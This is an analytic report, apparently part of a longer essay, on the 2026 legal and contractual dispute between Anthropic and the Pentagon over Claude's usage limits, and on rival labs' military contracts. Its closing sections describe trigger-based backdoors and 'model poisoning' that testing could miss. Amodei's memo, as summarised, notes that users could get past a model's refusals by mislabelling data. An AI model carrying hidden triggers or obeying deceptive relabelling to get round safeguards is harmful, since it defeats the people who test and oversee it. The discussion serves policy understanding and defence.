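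AFPI's chief legal affairs officer was blunter in April. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, wrote that Anthropic wanted to be treated as the future of American power "right up until American power asks something of it". In AFPI's view, once a company is entangled with national security operations, the government may treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as supply-chain concerns. AFPI also suggested that Anthropic objected to some uses only after the military had started using Claude in sensitive work. That is misleading, because the two limits had been in the Pentagon's usage policy all along, and the Pentagon had accepted them before it decided they were unacceptable.

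Few others took the government's side in court. Thayer's is the only friend-of-the-court brief for the government in the copy of the Washington docket published by Krumins and Ligon. Anthropic's supporters filed fifteen on 22 April alone. Those supporters included former civilian heads of the armed services, former senior national security officials and Leon Panetta, a defense secretary under President Obama. Retired senior officers had joined a brief for the company in March.

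The imbalance may exaggerate Anthropic's support on the underlying question, because a person can oppose the designation and still think the Pentagon should control how it uses AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, sided with Anthropic, but Hwang and Roland (2026) began their argument in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* by acknowledging that Congress gave the Pentagon "substantial power to mitigate supply-chain risks".

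### Declining Claude and labeling Anthropic

Hardly anyone disputes that the Pentagon may decline Claude. The district court called it "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" in the same ruling that struck down the Section 3252 designation. Anthropic's own lawyer told the Washington judges in May that the government could simply decline to buy the product, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The veto argument is a good enough reason to keep Claude off GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon would not have to show that anyone at Anthropic meant any harm.

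The designation shuts Anthropic out of other companies' military contracts as well as its own. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures but invoked a rarely used supply-chain law instead.

Some of the Pentagon's supporters do not address this difference. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, an article on a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) welcomed the Washington ruling as proof that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Anthropic had never argued that the Pentagon must rely on it. The court decided a harder question in the government's favor by upholding the company's exclusion from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting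 of Anthropic*, 2026).

The government's best reason for the label is that Claude also reaches the military through contractors. Even if the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, Claude could remain in products that other firms sell to the military. The San Francisco judge replied that Michael had not mentioned this concern in his memo, and that ordinary rules seem to cover it. For example, contractors need a compelling reason to give a subcontract worth more than $45,000 to a company that the government has debarred.

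That rule has an exception for commercial off-the-shelf products, which might well include the standard version of Claude, so the government's worry has some basis. But under Hegseth's January policy, the Pentagon could have addressed it by requiring its contractors to supply only models that come with the "any lawful use" term. That would have excluded Claude without accusing Anthropic of anything.

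The six-month transition is also awkward for the government because it is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a war. A gradual withdrawal makes more sense if officials worried about depending on a supplier with inconvenient terms, since cutting off the model overnight would disrupt the work that relies on it. According to Krumins and Ligon, Anthropic complained to the Washington court that the Pentagon was ordering the company to keep supplying Claude while forbidding contractors to use it.

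## Anthropic's case for keeping two limits

Anthropic had a different reason for each of its two limits. It would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it thought the model was too unreliable. It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans because it thought US surveillance law had not kept up with AI. As models improve, the first objection could stop applying, while the second becomes stronger.

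### What the limits covered

Anthropic's usage policy contains many other rules. Ordinary customers may not use Claude to design weapons, exploit software flaws or watch people without their consent, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the San Francisco case. The company relaxed many of these rules for the government, so the Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. By February 2026 the Pentagon was also using it for operational planning and simulations, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

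The weapons limit applied only to fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets by themselves. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy. Under his definition, Claude could suggest targets as long as an officer decided whether to strike.

Both limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could neither see nor block a forbidden use, so the limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, which makes them a fairly weak protection for the public.

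### Lethal autonomous warfare

Anthropic's argument about weapons starts from the unreliability of language models. A model like Claude picks its words by sampling from a range of likely ones, so it can give two different answers to the same question, and it sometimes states false information with confidence. Such errors matter less in a draft memo, which someone can read before sending, than in a weapon that fires without human approval, where nobody would catch them. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, says that an error by Claude could contribute to the deaths of American service members or civilians.

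Anthropic has published no failure rate to support this, and it told the San Francisco court that it had never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. A company that hasn't tested its product for a dangerous job has good reason not to approve it for that job. But the lack of testing also means Anthropic was reasoning from Claude's general weaknesses rather than from seeing it fail as a weapon. The Pentagon tests models before it deploys them, and it could fairly argue that its own trials should decide whether a weapon is safe enough.

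Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make these systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. Joint research might have settled some of these questions. He also allowed that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", so he was asking for a delay rather than a permanent ban. But he didn't specify how reliable a model would have to be.

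Besides reliability, Amodei worried about having too few "fingers on the button", as he wrote in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Human soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but a handful of leaders could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Better engineering would make this problem worse, because more reliable drones would also carry out unlawful orders more reliably. So Anthropic might keep the weapons limit even after Claude passed its tests. In his February statement, Amodei also asked for "proper guardrails", which he said did not yet exist.

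Even so, he treated autonomous weapons as the harder case. He wrote in the essay that they had legitimate uses in defending democracies but required "extreme care and scrutiny" and safeguards. He reserved the phrase "bright red lines" for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda.

### Mass surveillance of Americans

Amodei proposed in the same essay that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He was firm that domestic mass surveillance is one of those exceptions.

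His legal argument is that surveillance law was written when analysis was slow. The government can lawfully obtain a great deal of information about Americans, but until recently it did not have enough people to go through it all. That shortage protected privacy even where the law did not, and AI removes that protection without any change in the law.

Amodei gave the example of a government recording every conversation people have in public places, which he thought would probably be constitutional. In the past officials could have done little with so many recordings, but an AI system could transcribe and compare them all and work out the political loyalties of most citizens.

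Purchased data is a more realistic example, and Amodei used it in February. Data brokers collect records from phone apps and websites and sell them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But no federal statute stops an agency from buying similar records from a broker, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in the Washington case. They also argued, in the brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), that intelligence agencies take a narrow view of how far the Constitution protects such data.

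If the Pentagon bought a year of location records for every phone in a large city and the owners' browsing histories, it could ask Claude to work out who each person was, where they worshipped, which protests they had attended and whom they met. A contract for "all lawful uses" would allow this if the purchase was legal and no other law barred the analysis, but Anthropic's limit would prohibit it.

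The government already buys data of this kind. The ACLU and CDT cited press reports from 2020 and 2021 that the military was buying location data from ordinary apps and that intelligence analysts were using Americans' phone locations without warrants. Those reports concern the data, not the use of Claude to analyze it. But the talks reportedly broke down in February over this kind of analysis, so Anthropic's worry was plausible.

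Anthropic also had a technical concern about surveillance. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told the Pentagon by email that using Claude this way could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". This is a smaller point, since better instructions or training might fix it. The main argument doesn't depend on Claude making mistakes, because Amodei would be at least as troubled by a model that profiled everyone accurately.

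### The offer to help the Pentagon leave

On 26 February Amodei publicly repeated the offer he had made in his emails to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He wrote that choosing contractors was the Pentagon's prerogative, and that if it dropped Anthropic, the company would try to avoid "any disruption to ongoing military planning, operations, or other critical missions" and would keep Claude available for as long as the change took.

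His one condition was that Claude would stay available on the terms Anthropic had already proposed. The two limits would then have applied throughout the transition, while Hegseth was demanding unrestricted access.

The offer is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to trap the military into accepting its rules. Its lawyers took the same position in Washington, writing that if the two sides could not agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together". But the Pentagon relied on Claude for classified work, so for some months it would have had to choose between accepting Anthropic's terms and seriously losing capability.

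### Whether a company should set limits

The Pentagon's main objection was that a private company was making military policy. Anthropic can reply that refusing to sell a product for some purpose doesn't stop the government from pursuing that purpose. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. Congress and the president could still decide what the military should do, and the Pentagon could use another vendor to help do it.

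This reply leaves Anthropic in an awkward position. Its limits do little to protect anyone from surveillance or unreliable weapons if other companies will do the work, but the industry really would be setting national policy if every company refused. Anthropic's answer is partly about its own conscience. It told the San Francisco court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That is a good reason for a company to turn down a contract, even if the refusal changes nothing else.

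The objection is also stronger against the surveillance limit than the weapons limit. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customers about how its product fails, so Anthropic was well placed to judge whether Claude could safely control a weapon. It has no special authority on how much privacy Americans should have. Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from what Anthropic knew about its models, which fits the weapons limit but covers only part of the case for the surveillance limit. On surveillance, he was asking the Pentagon to follow the law as he thought it should be.

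In his January essay, Amodei listed AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to seize power, conceding that this was "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to write, and noted that they lack the legitimacy of a state. He also worried about democratic governments. One safeguard against their turning the army or the intelligence services on their own people is that doing so requires many people to cooperate, and AI reduces that number. He wanted Congress to pass stronger civil liberties laws and raised the possibility of a constitutional amendment. On this view, the surveillance limit was a stopgap until the law offered stronger protection.

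That is a reasonable defense of the limit, although Congress may never pass such a law. Legislators sometimes leave a practice legal on purpose. Amodei wrote that the purchase of Americans' data had "generated bipartisan opposition in Congress", but a supplier who treats that opposition as law is guessing at what elected officials will decide.

### Whether the limits were necessary or clear

Another objection is that the limits banned things that were already illegal or that nobody planned to do. Amodei anticipated the legal part in January, when he wrote that some people would say the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, already prohibits mass surveillance. He meant his street-corner example to show that the amendment doesn't cover everything, and the trade in personal data is a more convincing example.

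Anthropic's lawyers pointed out in April that Hegseth had "never claimed any intent" to use Claude for either purpose. They were arguing that the Pentagon had faced no emergency, but if the military had no such plans, it would also have lost very little by accepting the limits. Amodei had told officials that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation.

The Pentagon can ask in return why Anthropic would risk so much to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. On autonomous weapons, the two sides do seem to have disagreed mostly about future uses and who would decide on them. Surveillance is different if the talks did end over bulk data about Americans, because a clause limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses would not have stopped it from analyzing that data.

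The limits were also vague, which is a more serious problem for Anthropic. It sometimes described the surveillance limit as covering "mass surveillance of Americans", which would include an American living in Paris, and sometimes as covering "mass domestic surveillance", which would instead include a French tourist in Chicago. Neither phrase specifies how many people a search must cover to count as "mass". The permission to analyze foreign intelligence makes the limit even harder to apply, because messages collected from foreigners abroad often include their correspondence with Americans.

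Weapons raise similar questions. A missile-defense system may have to fire within seconds, too fast for a person to approve each shot, but it destroys missiles, not people. Anthropic was prepared to allow that use, judging by an NBC News headline of 25 February that the company cited in its complaint. A drone that picks its own target in an area chosen by a soldier is harder to classify, because the soldier and the machine each make part of the decision.

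Anthropic proposed contract language expressly giving up any veto over operations, according to its appeal brief. It also couldn't see or stop what the military did, so Pentagon officials would have been the first to interpret the limits. If they misjudged a borderline case, the likely result was a contract dispute afterwards. The alternative, relying on the law, was not perfectly clear either, because lawyers disagree about which kinds of data analysis are lawful. Still, a commander can ask a government lawyer what the law allows, but would have had to guess what Anthropic meant by "mass". Precise definitions would have helped both sides more than further argument about principles.

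Some critics thought the weapons limit allowed too much. According to Tech Justice Law's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), four organizations filed a brief in the San Francisco case supporting neither side. They argued that Anthropic had overlooked the danger to civilians from partly autonomous AI. An officer who approves a long list of AI-generated targets without properly checking them satisfies Anthropic's definition of human involvement, but that approval may not make the people on the list any safer. Anthropic's reliability argument applies here, because a model too error-prone to fire a weapon can also make errors when it recommends a target. Anthropic answers that a person can catch those errors, but the person needs enough time and information to do so.

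### The limits since February

Anthropic appears to have kept both limits up to early December 2026. Its lawyers defended both in their April brief, and it was still fighting the Washington designation in October.

Later in 2026, after the release of Mythos, Amodei was more specific in *Policy on the AI Exponential* about the laws he wants. He again accepted that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies. He proposed that courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, should oversee such weapons, possibly by giving judges or a legal review panel control of an "off switch". He also wanted to ban the weapons' use against Americans, including by the police.

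On surveillance, he asked Congress to stop the government from buying Americans' data for bulk analysis. If Congress did, much of what Anthropic's surveillance limit forbids would become illegal, and the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause would exclude it too.

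## The terms OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused to do. OpenAI and Google say they still rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI has published part of its contract, and its limits resemble Anthropic's but have more exceptions. Google's terms are known only from press reports, and xAI has not published its terms.

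### The portal and the classified networks

Most of the argument over limits concerns classified networks, where the military does intelligence work and plans operations. The clause matters much less on GenAI.mil. A source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) expected staff on unclassified systems to "make their PowerPoint slides a little bit more quickly", not to develop autonomous weapons. Axios also reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military use.

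OpenAI announced its terms for the portal on 9 February. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes safeguards built into the models and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses", but does not mention surveillance or weapons. OpenAI published its limits on those almost three weeks later, as part of an agreement for classified work, so the limits may not cover ChatGPT Mil.

OpenAI seems to have given the Pentagon what Anthropic refused on the portal, but the concession was small. The Pentagon could conceivably use an unclassified site for surveillance, because purchased records of Americans' movements need not be classified. But GenAI.mil has no API, and a chat window is poorly suited to searching millions of location records.

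### OpenAI's contract wording

OpenAI signed its classified agreement on 27 February, the day the talks with Anthropic collapsed. It explained the deal the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added contract language on 2 March. The company listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The third was not one of Anthropic's two limits.

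OpenAI's published text allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", but bars it from being used to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The restriction is therefore only as strict as those rules. The main one, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon decided that a particular weapon needed no human control, Anthropic's clause would still forbid using the system to direct it independently, while OpenAI's would not.

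The first version of the surveillance terms was similarly weak. In it, the Pentagon agreed to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statutes and its own directives, and "unconstrained monitoring" was ruled out. These terms would not have satisfied Amodei, because Anthropic's main worry was surveillance that is already legal. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance "misleading at best".

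The amendment of 2 March is considerably stronger. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including deliberate tracking or monitoring with purchased personal data. OpenAI also said that the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement.

The ban on using purchased data is close to what Anthropic had wanted. Amodei told his staff that, near the end of the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. If he was right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI on Monday much of what it had refused Anthropic the week before. That would also help explain why Michael thought a deal with Anthropic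 was "very close" on 4 March.

The remaining difference lies mostly in the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". When US agencies collect Americans' messages while spying on foreigners, they call the collection "incidental" and treat it as legal. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon AI official called the wording a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers from existing databases as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his point is sound, because the published text doesn't define "surveillance".

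OpenAI also misstated the law. Katrina Mulligan, its national security chief, told a user on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to acquire or analyze commercially available data at scale. But military intelligence analysts had already used purchased phone locations, and the Pentagon had said the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers approved.

OpenAI says a change in the law would not loosen its limits, because the contract refers to today's laws and policies and the Pentagon must keep to those standards. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the date of Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing weapons, but the sentence about human control has no date, so it could mean whatever policy is in force at the time. Other parts of the contract may settle the question. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, which is roughly the remedy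 Anthropic would have had.

### OpenAI's "safety stack"

OpenAI relies on technical controls, which it calls its "safety stack", as well as the contract. The controls include classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. OpenAI says it will run and update these itself, with "full discretion", and that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will stay involved.

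The model also runs only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI argues that this makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because they would need a model on the device. A drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link would need one. But cloud networks can also run automated decision-making systems, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* noted, although they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. A model in a data center could in principle choose targets and send them to a connected weapon.

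If OpenAI's description is accurate, it has more practical power over the military's use of its model than Anthropic ever had. Anthropic could not see or block a forbidden use of Claude, yet Hegseth accused it of seeking a veto. OpenAI could presumably set a classifier to refuse a request during an operation. Altman has told staff that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions" and that Hegseth has ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. Those statements are consistent with OpenAI setting the filters in advance and the Pentagon deciding everything else, but they leave unclear what happens when a filter blocks something a commander wants.

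The contract's 27 February amendment may answer that in a section headed "System Oversight", but the government has redacted the entire section, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a lawsuit. The amendment also lets the company's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands.

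Another released document describes models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI said that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Pentagon later said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. OpenAI's denial may well be right, since the Pentagon now agrees with it, but neither has released the correct version. The draft still shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, which would leave less for a safety stack to do.

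### Amodei's memo and OpenAI's reply

Amodei attacked these safeguards in a memo sent to more than 2,000 employees on 27 February, hours after the break with the Pentagon. He called such approaches "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He gave no basis for the percentages but did give technical reasons for his view.

Amodei wrote that a model cannot determine from a prompt whether a human will review its answer before a weapon fires, whether the data it is analyzing belongs to Americans or foreigners, or whether people consented to the use of their data. A user could therefore get around a refusal by "misinforming the model about the data". For example, the model may process phone locations from Chicago if an analyst labels them as foreign. Amodei also did not regard the Pentagon's policy on human control of weapons as a constraint, since Hegseth could change it by himself.

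This is a good argument against relying on the model alone. OpenAI's best answer is that its cleared staff can learn things about a project that the model cannot, though a few engineers could hardly follow everything the military does. OpenAI wrote on 28 February that other labs had reduced their technical guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. That was a fair description of Anthropic. The Chicago analyst would have broken Anthropic's contract, but the company would probably never have found out.

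In his memo, Amodei was criticizing the original, weaker version of OpenAI's contract, which OpenAI had amended two days before the memo became public on 4 March. Altman had by then admitted that the original deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On the day of the leak, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy in the US, said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated" and that the company had three months to work out technical details. OpenAI had therefore been too quick to say on 28 February that it was "confident" the forbidden uses could not happen.

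Altman replied only indirectly, saying on 5 March that it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). Amodei apologized the same day for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Nolan reported no retraction of the technical criticism. OpenAI still opposed the supply chain designation and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every lab, including Anthropic.

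### Google and xAI

Google reached its classified agreement in late April, one day after more than 580 employees signed a letter urging it not to. According to The Next Web, the company confirmed the deal, which permits "any lawful government purpose". The other details come mainly from a report in The Information, and the full contract is classified, as Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* noted.

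In the reported text of Google's contract, the two sides agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance at home unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the oversight condition seems to apply to both uses. If so, the clause would not even discourage mass surveillance that had proper human supervision. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that the contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

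Google therefore appears to have conceded more than OpenAI. Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, complained of "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson repeated the condition in reply, saying the company remained committed to the consensus against both uses "without appropriate human oversight".

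xAI had agreed first. A defense official confirmed its classified deal in February to the reporters of Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), who wrote that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. The company did not respond to their questions. It may have negotiated exceptions in private, but nobody has reported any.

The papers released to The Intercept do little to fill these gaps. None of the Google or xAI documents has a section on system oversight like OpenAI's, but the government had not yet released those two companies' contracts for classified networks, which may include one.

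| | OpenAI | Google (as reported) | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | Bars intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without human oversight | No limit made public | Bans mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not" be used without human oversight | No limit made public | Bans lethal autonomous warfare |
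| Who decides | Pentagon on operations, OpenAI on its filters | Pentagon, with no Google veto | Not public | Pentagon, within the two limits |
| Technical enforcement | Cloud only, with OpenAI's filters and cleared staff | Google adjusts filters on request | Not public | Anthropic cannot see or block a use |

Suppose the Pentagon wanted to use purchased phone records to identify everyone at a protest, and its lawyers approved. Anthropic's terms would forbid this if it counted as "mass" surveillance. OpenAI's amended terms would probably forbid it too, since the tracking would be deliberate. Google could object that its model should not be used this way, but the Pentagon could reply that a human was supervising. Under the one term reported for xAI, the lawyers' approval would be enough to allow it.

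### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7, "for lawful operational use". According to Breaking Defense (2026), it named seven companies in the morning (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI) and added Oracle a few hours later. Some reports therefore count seven firms and others eight.

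The Pentagon had a narrower range of models than the list suggests. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are large cloud computing providers. Warren noted in July that Reflection, a startup, had not yet publicly released a model.

Anthropic was missing even though Claude had been the first leading model on those networks. Michael said that day that the company was still a supply chain risk but called its Mythos model "a separate national security moment" (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Some officials reportedly hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

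*Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Department of War's announcement of the deals, does not say whether all eight companies accepted the same terms. Warren asked Hegseth for the full contracts, and whether he had offered any of the eight narrower language than he offered Anthropic in February. OpenAI's amendment of 2 March gives reason to suspect that he had. If so, the Pentagon could accept some written limits on surveillance, and its dispute with Anthropic was partly about which company was asking for them.

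## Could Anthropic tamper with a model the military uses?

Anthropic apparently has no way to change or switch off a copy of Claude that is already running on the Pentagon's systems. It could in principle hide something in a new version before handing it over, but so could any other AI developer.

Emil Michael's memo of 2 March warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, that the model might contain a hidden backdoor, that it might "drift" after deployment, and that Anthropic might alter a new version without telling anyone. By the summer the government's lawyers were defending only the last of these warnings.

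### How Claude reaches Pentagon systems

Claude never ran on GenAI.mil, so the evidence comes from other military systems. Most of the technical details come from court declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Both have an obvious interest in the answer, but the Pentagon and its contractors run these systems and could have pointed out any mistakes. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had offered nothing to contradict the declarations. The government's lawyers also relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in one of their arguments.

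Anthropic trains a model and gives it to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test it before anyone may use it in operations. The testers enter prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with a baseline and with what people would write. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot see what staff type into it, and cannot access it, change it or shut it down.

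Anthropic cannot update Claude the way a conventional software company sends out a patch to change a few lines of a program. A language model is a huge set of numbers that training produces, and the numbers in a deployed copy don't change as people use it. To change the model on a Pentagon system, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through testing and approval again.

### Interference with a running model

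In the memo's main technical warning, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He did not explain how Anthropic could do this.

In April Anthropic told the Washington appeals court that it had no "kill switch", Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The San Francisco judge said at a hearing on 30 July that no evidence had emerged that the company could sabotage Claude after delivery, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account. Anthropic could still refuse to supply newer versions, which would leave the Pentagon with an aging but working model. OpenAI, which runs the filters on its own classified service, could presumably interrupt an operation more easily.

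In ordinary software, a backdoor is a secret way into a system, such as a hidden password. Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models is good evidence against a backdoor of this kind. In AI research, the word can also mean behavior that a model has been trained to show only when a trigger appears. A model might write sound computer code until it sees a particular phrase, then start adding security flaws. This second kind of backdoor would work even on a sealed military network, because nobody would need to reach the model after delivery.

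Michael did not say which kind he had in mind. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The district court found nothing in the government's records that described, even in outline, how such a backdoor would work. The government did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic technology already in use had found wrongdoing. A clean audit can miss a well-hidden trigger, but the allegation is left without evidence.

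Michael's warning about drift was wrong about deployed models. He wrote that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot introduce data into a model it cannot reach. A fixed model does become less useful as the world changes, and a replacement may behave differently in ways nobody intended. Any buyer of AI faces both problems, whether or not it trusts the seller.

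### How the government's claim changed

Michael repeated the shutdown claim in a declaration of 17 March, after Anthropic sued. He said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would "alter or even shut off" the Pentagon's use of Claude before or during a military operation. His next declaration, on 24 March, omitted that claim. In the section on Anthropic's access to its models, he discussed only the risk from updates.

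The government's later briefs kept to this narrower position. They described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliberately corrupt a new version before delivering it. One filing said that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

Michael Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, told the judge on 30 July that the government had changed its argument only after the company showed that it had no control over deployed models. He called the change "powerful evidence of pretext", according to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of the hearing for the legal site Lawfare. The judge largely agreed and listed the shifting justifications among her reasons for finding the designation arbitrary.

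The change is partly defensible. Lawyers should drop a factual claim when they learn it is wrong, and the government did not invent its worry about new versions for the lawsuit. Michael's memo had already mentioned an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" that could introduce vulnerabilities. But instead of admitting a mistake, the government said the abandoned claim was not its real concern, which is hard to believe because Michael had emphasized it so heavily in March.

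Hegseth therefore signed the designation based on a memo whose main technical claim was false. The judge thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the Pentagon had asked.

### An altered new version

The government's remaining argument starts with how hard it is to inspect an AI model. James Harlow, its lawyer at the July hearing, said that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that the manufacturer followed the specifications, but that AI is "staggeringly opaque". The Pentagon also wants the latest models, and each new one it installed would give Anthropic another chance to add an undisclosed guardrail. Harlow argued that an Anthropic executive's question about a military operation had revealed a "corporate moral judgment" that might end up in a later version.

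Anthropic could tamper with a model, because it controls the training and knows far more about the model than any buyer can. But, as Mongan replied, the same is true of every leading AI developer. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. One of the Washington appeals judges had also used the phrase "black box" in May, according to Bloomberg Government. The San Francisco judge asked Harlow why AI was so different from drones, since a manufacturer could hide a self-destruct function in the software of any new shipment. The judge later wrote that many military technology suppliers could try to sneak unwanted functions into an update.

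Trust was the only remaining difference between Anthropic and the others. MLex's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* summarized the government's position as the opacity and speed of AI development "on top of a trust breakdown". But distrust of a company is weak evidence about what is in its model.

Officials also did not act as though they expected Anthropic to tamper with its models. They said they feared new models from Anthropic, yet the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying one, Mythos, in April. In July, the judge asked whether agencies doing national security work had expanded their use of Claude. Harlow objected to the question on national security grounds and said that any later use was irrelevant to the original decision.

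The government had made another awkward concession in March. Its lawyer agreed that a military contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system without violating the Section 3252 designation, according to *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the San Francisco judge's order of 26 March. Getting Claude to write flawed code would be an obvious way for Anthropic to sabotage such a system. Human programmers might catch the flaws, but a government seriously worried about poisoning would hardly have allowed contractors to use the tool this way.

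The revised claim better explains the six-month phase-out. If the danger lies in future versions, the Pentagon could safely keep using a version it had already tested while it looked for a replacement. By the same reasoning, it could have protected itself by refusing to install anything new from Anthropic, though it would have fallen behind as newer models came out. It did not dispute that it controls when a new model goes into service. Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models also leaves little time to carefully test any company's product.

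### What testing can find

The district court found that the government had offered no evidence that the existing tests were inadequate. Michael's memo did not discuss the tests. The court's finding was about the government's evidence, so it does not establish whether the tests would catch a developer who was trying to hide something.

The tests in the court record prompt the model and are good at finding problems that appear in ordinary use. A hidden trigger that makes the model write flawed code, for example, is much harder to find. It could be any phrase, date or combination of circumstances, and testers would have to hit on it by chance, so a model that passes ten thousand tests may still have one.

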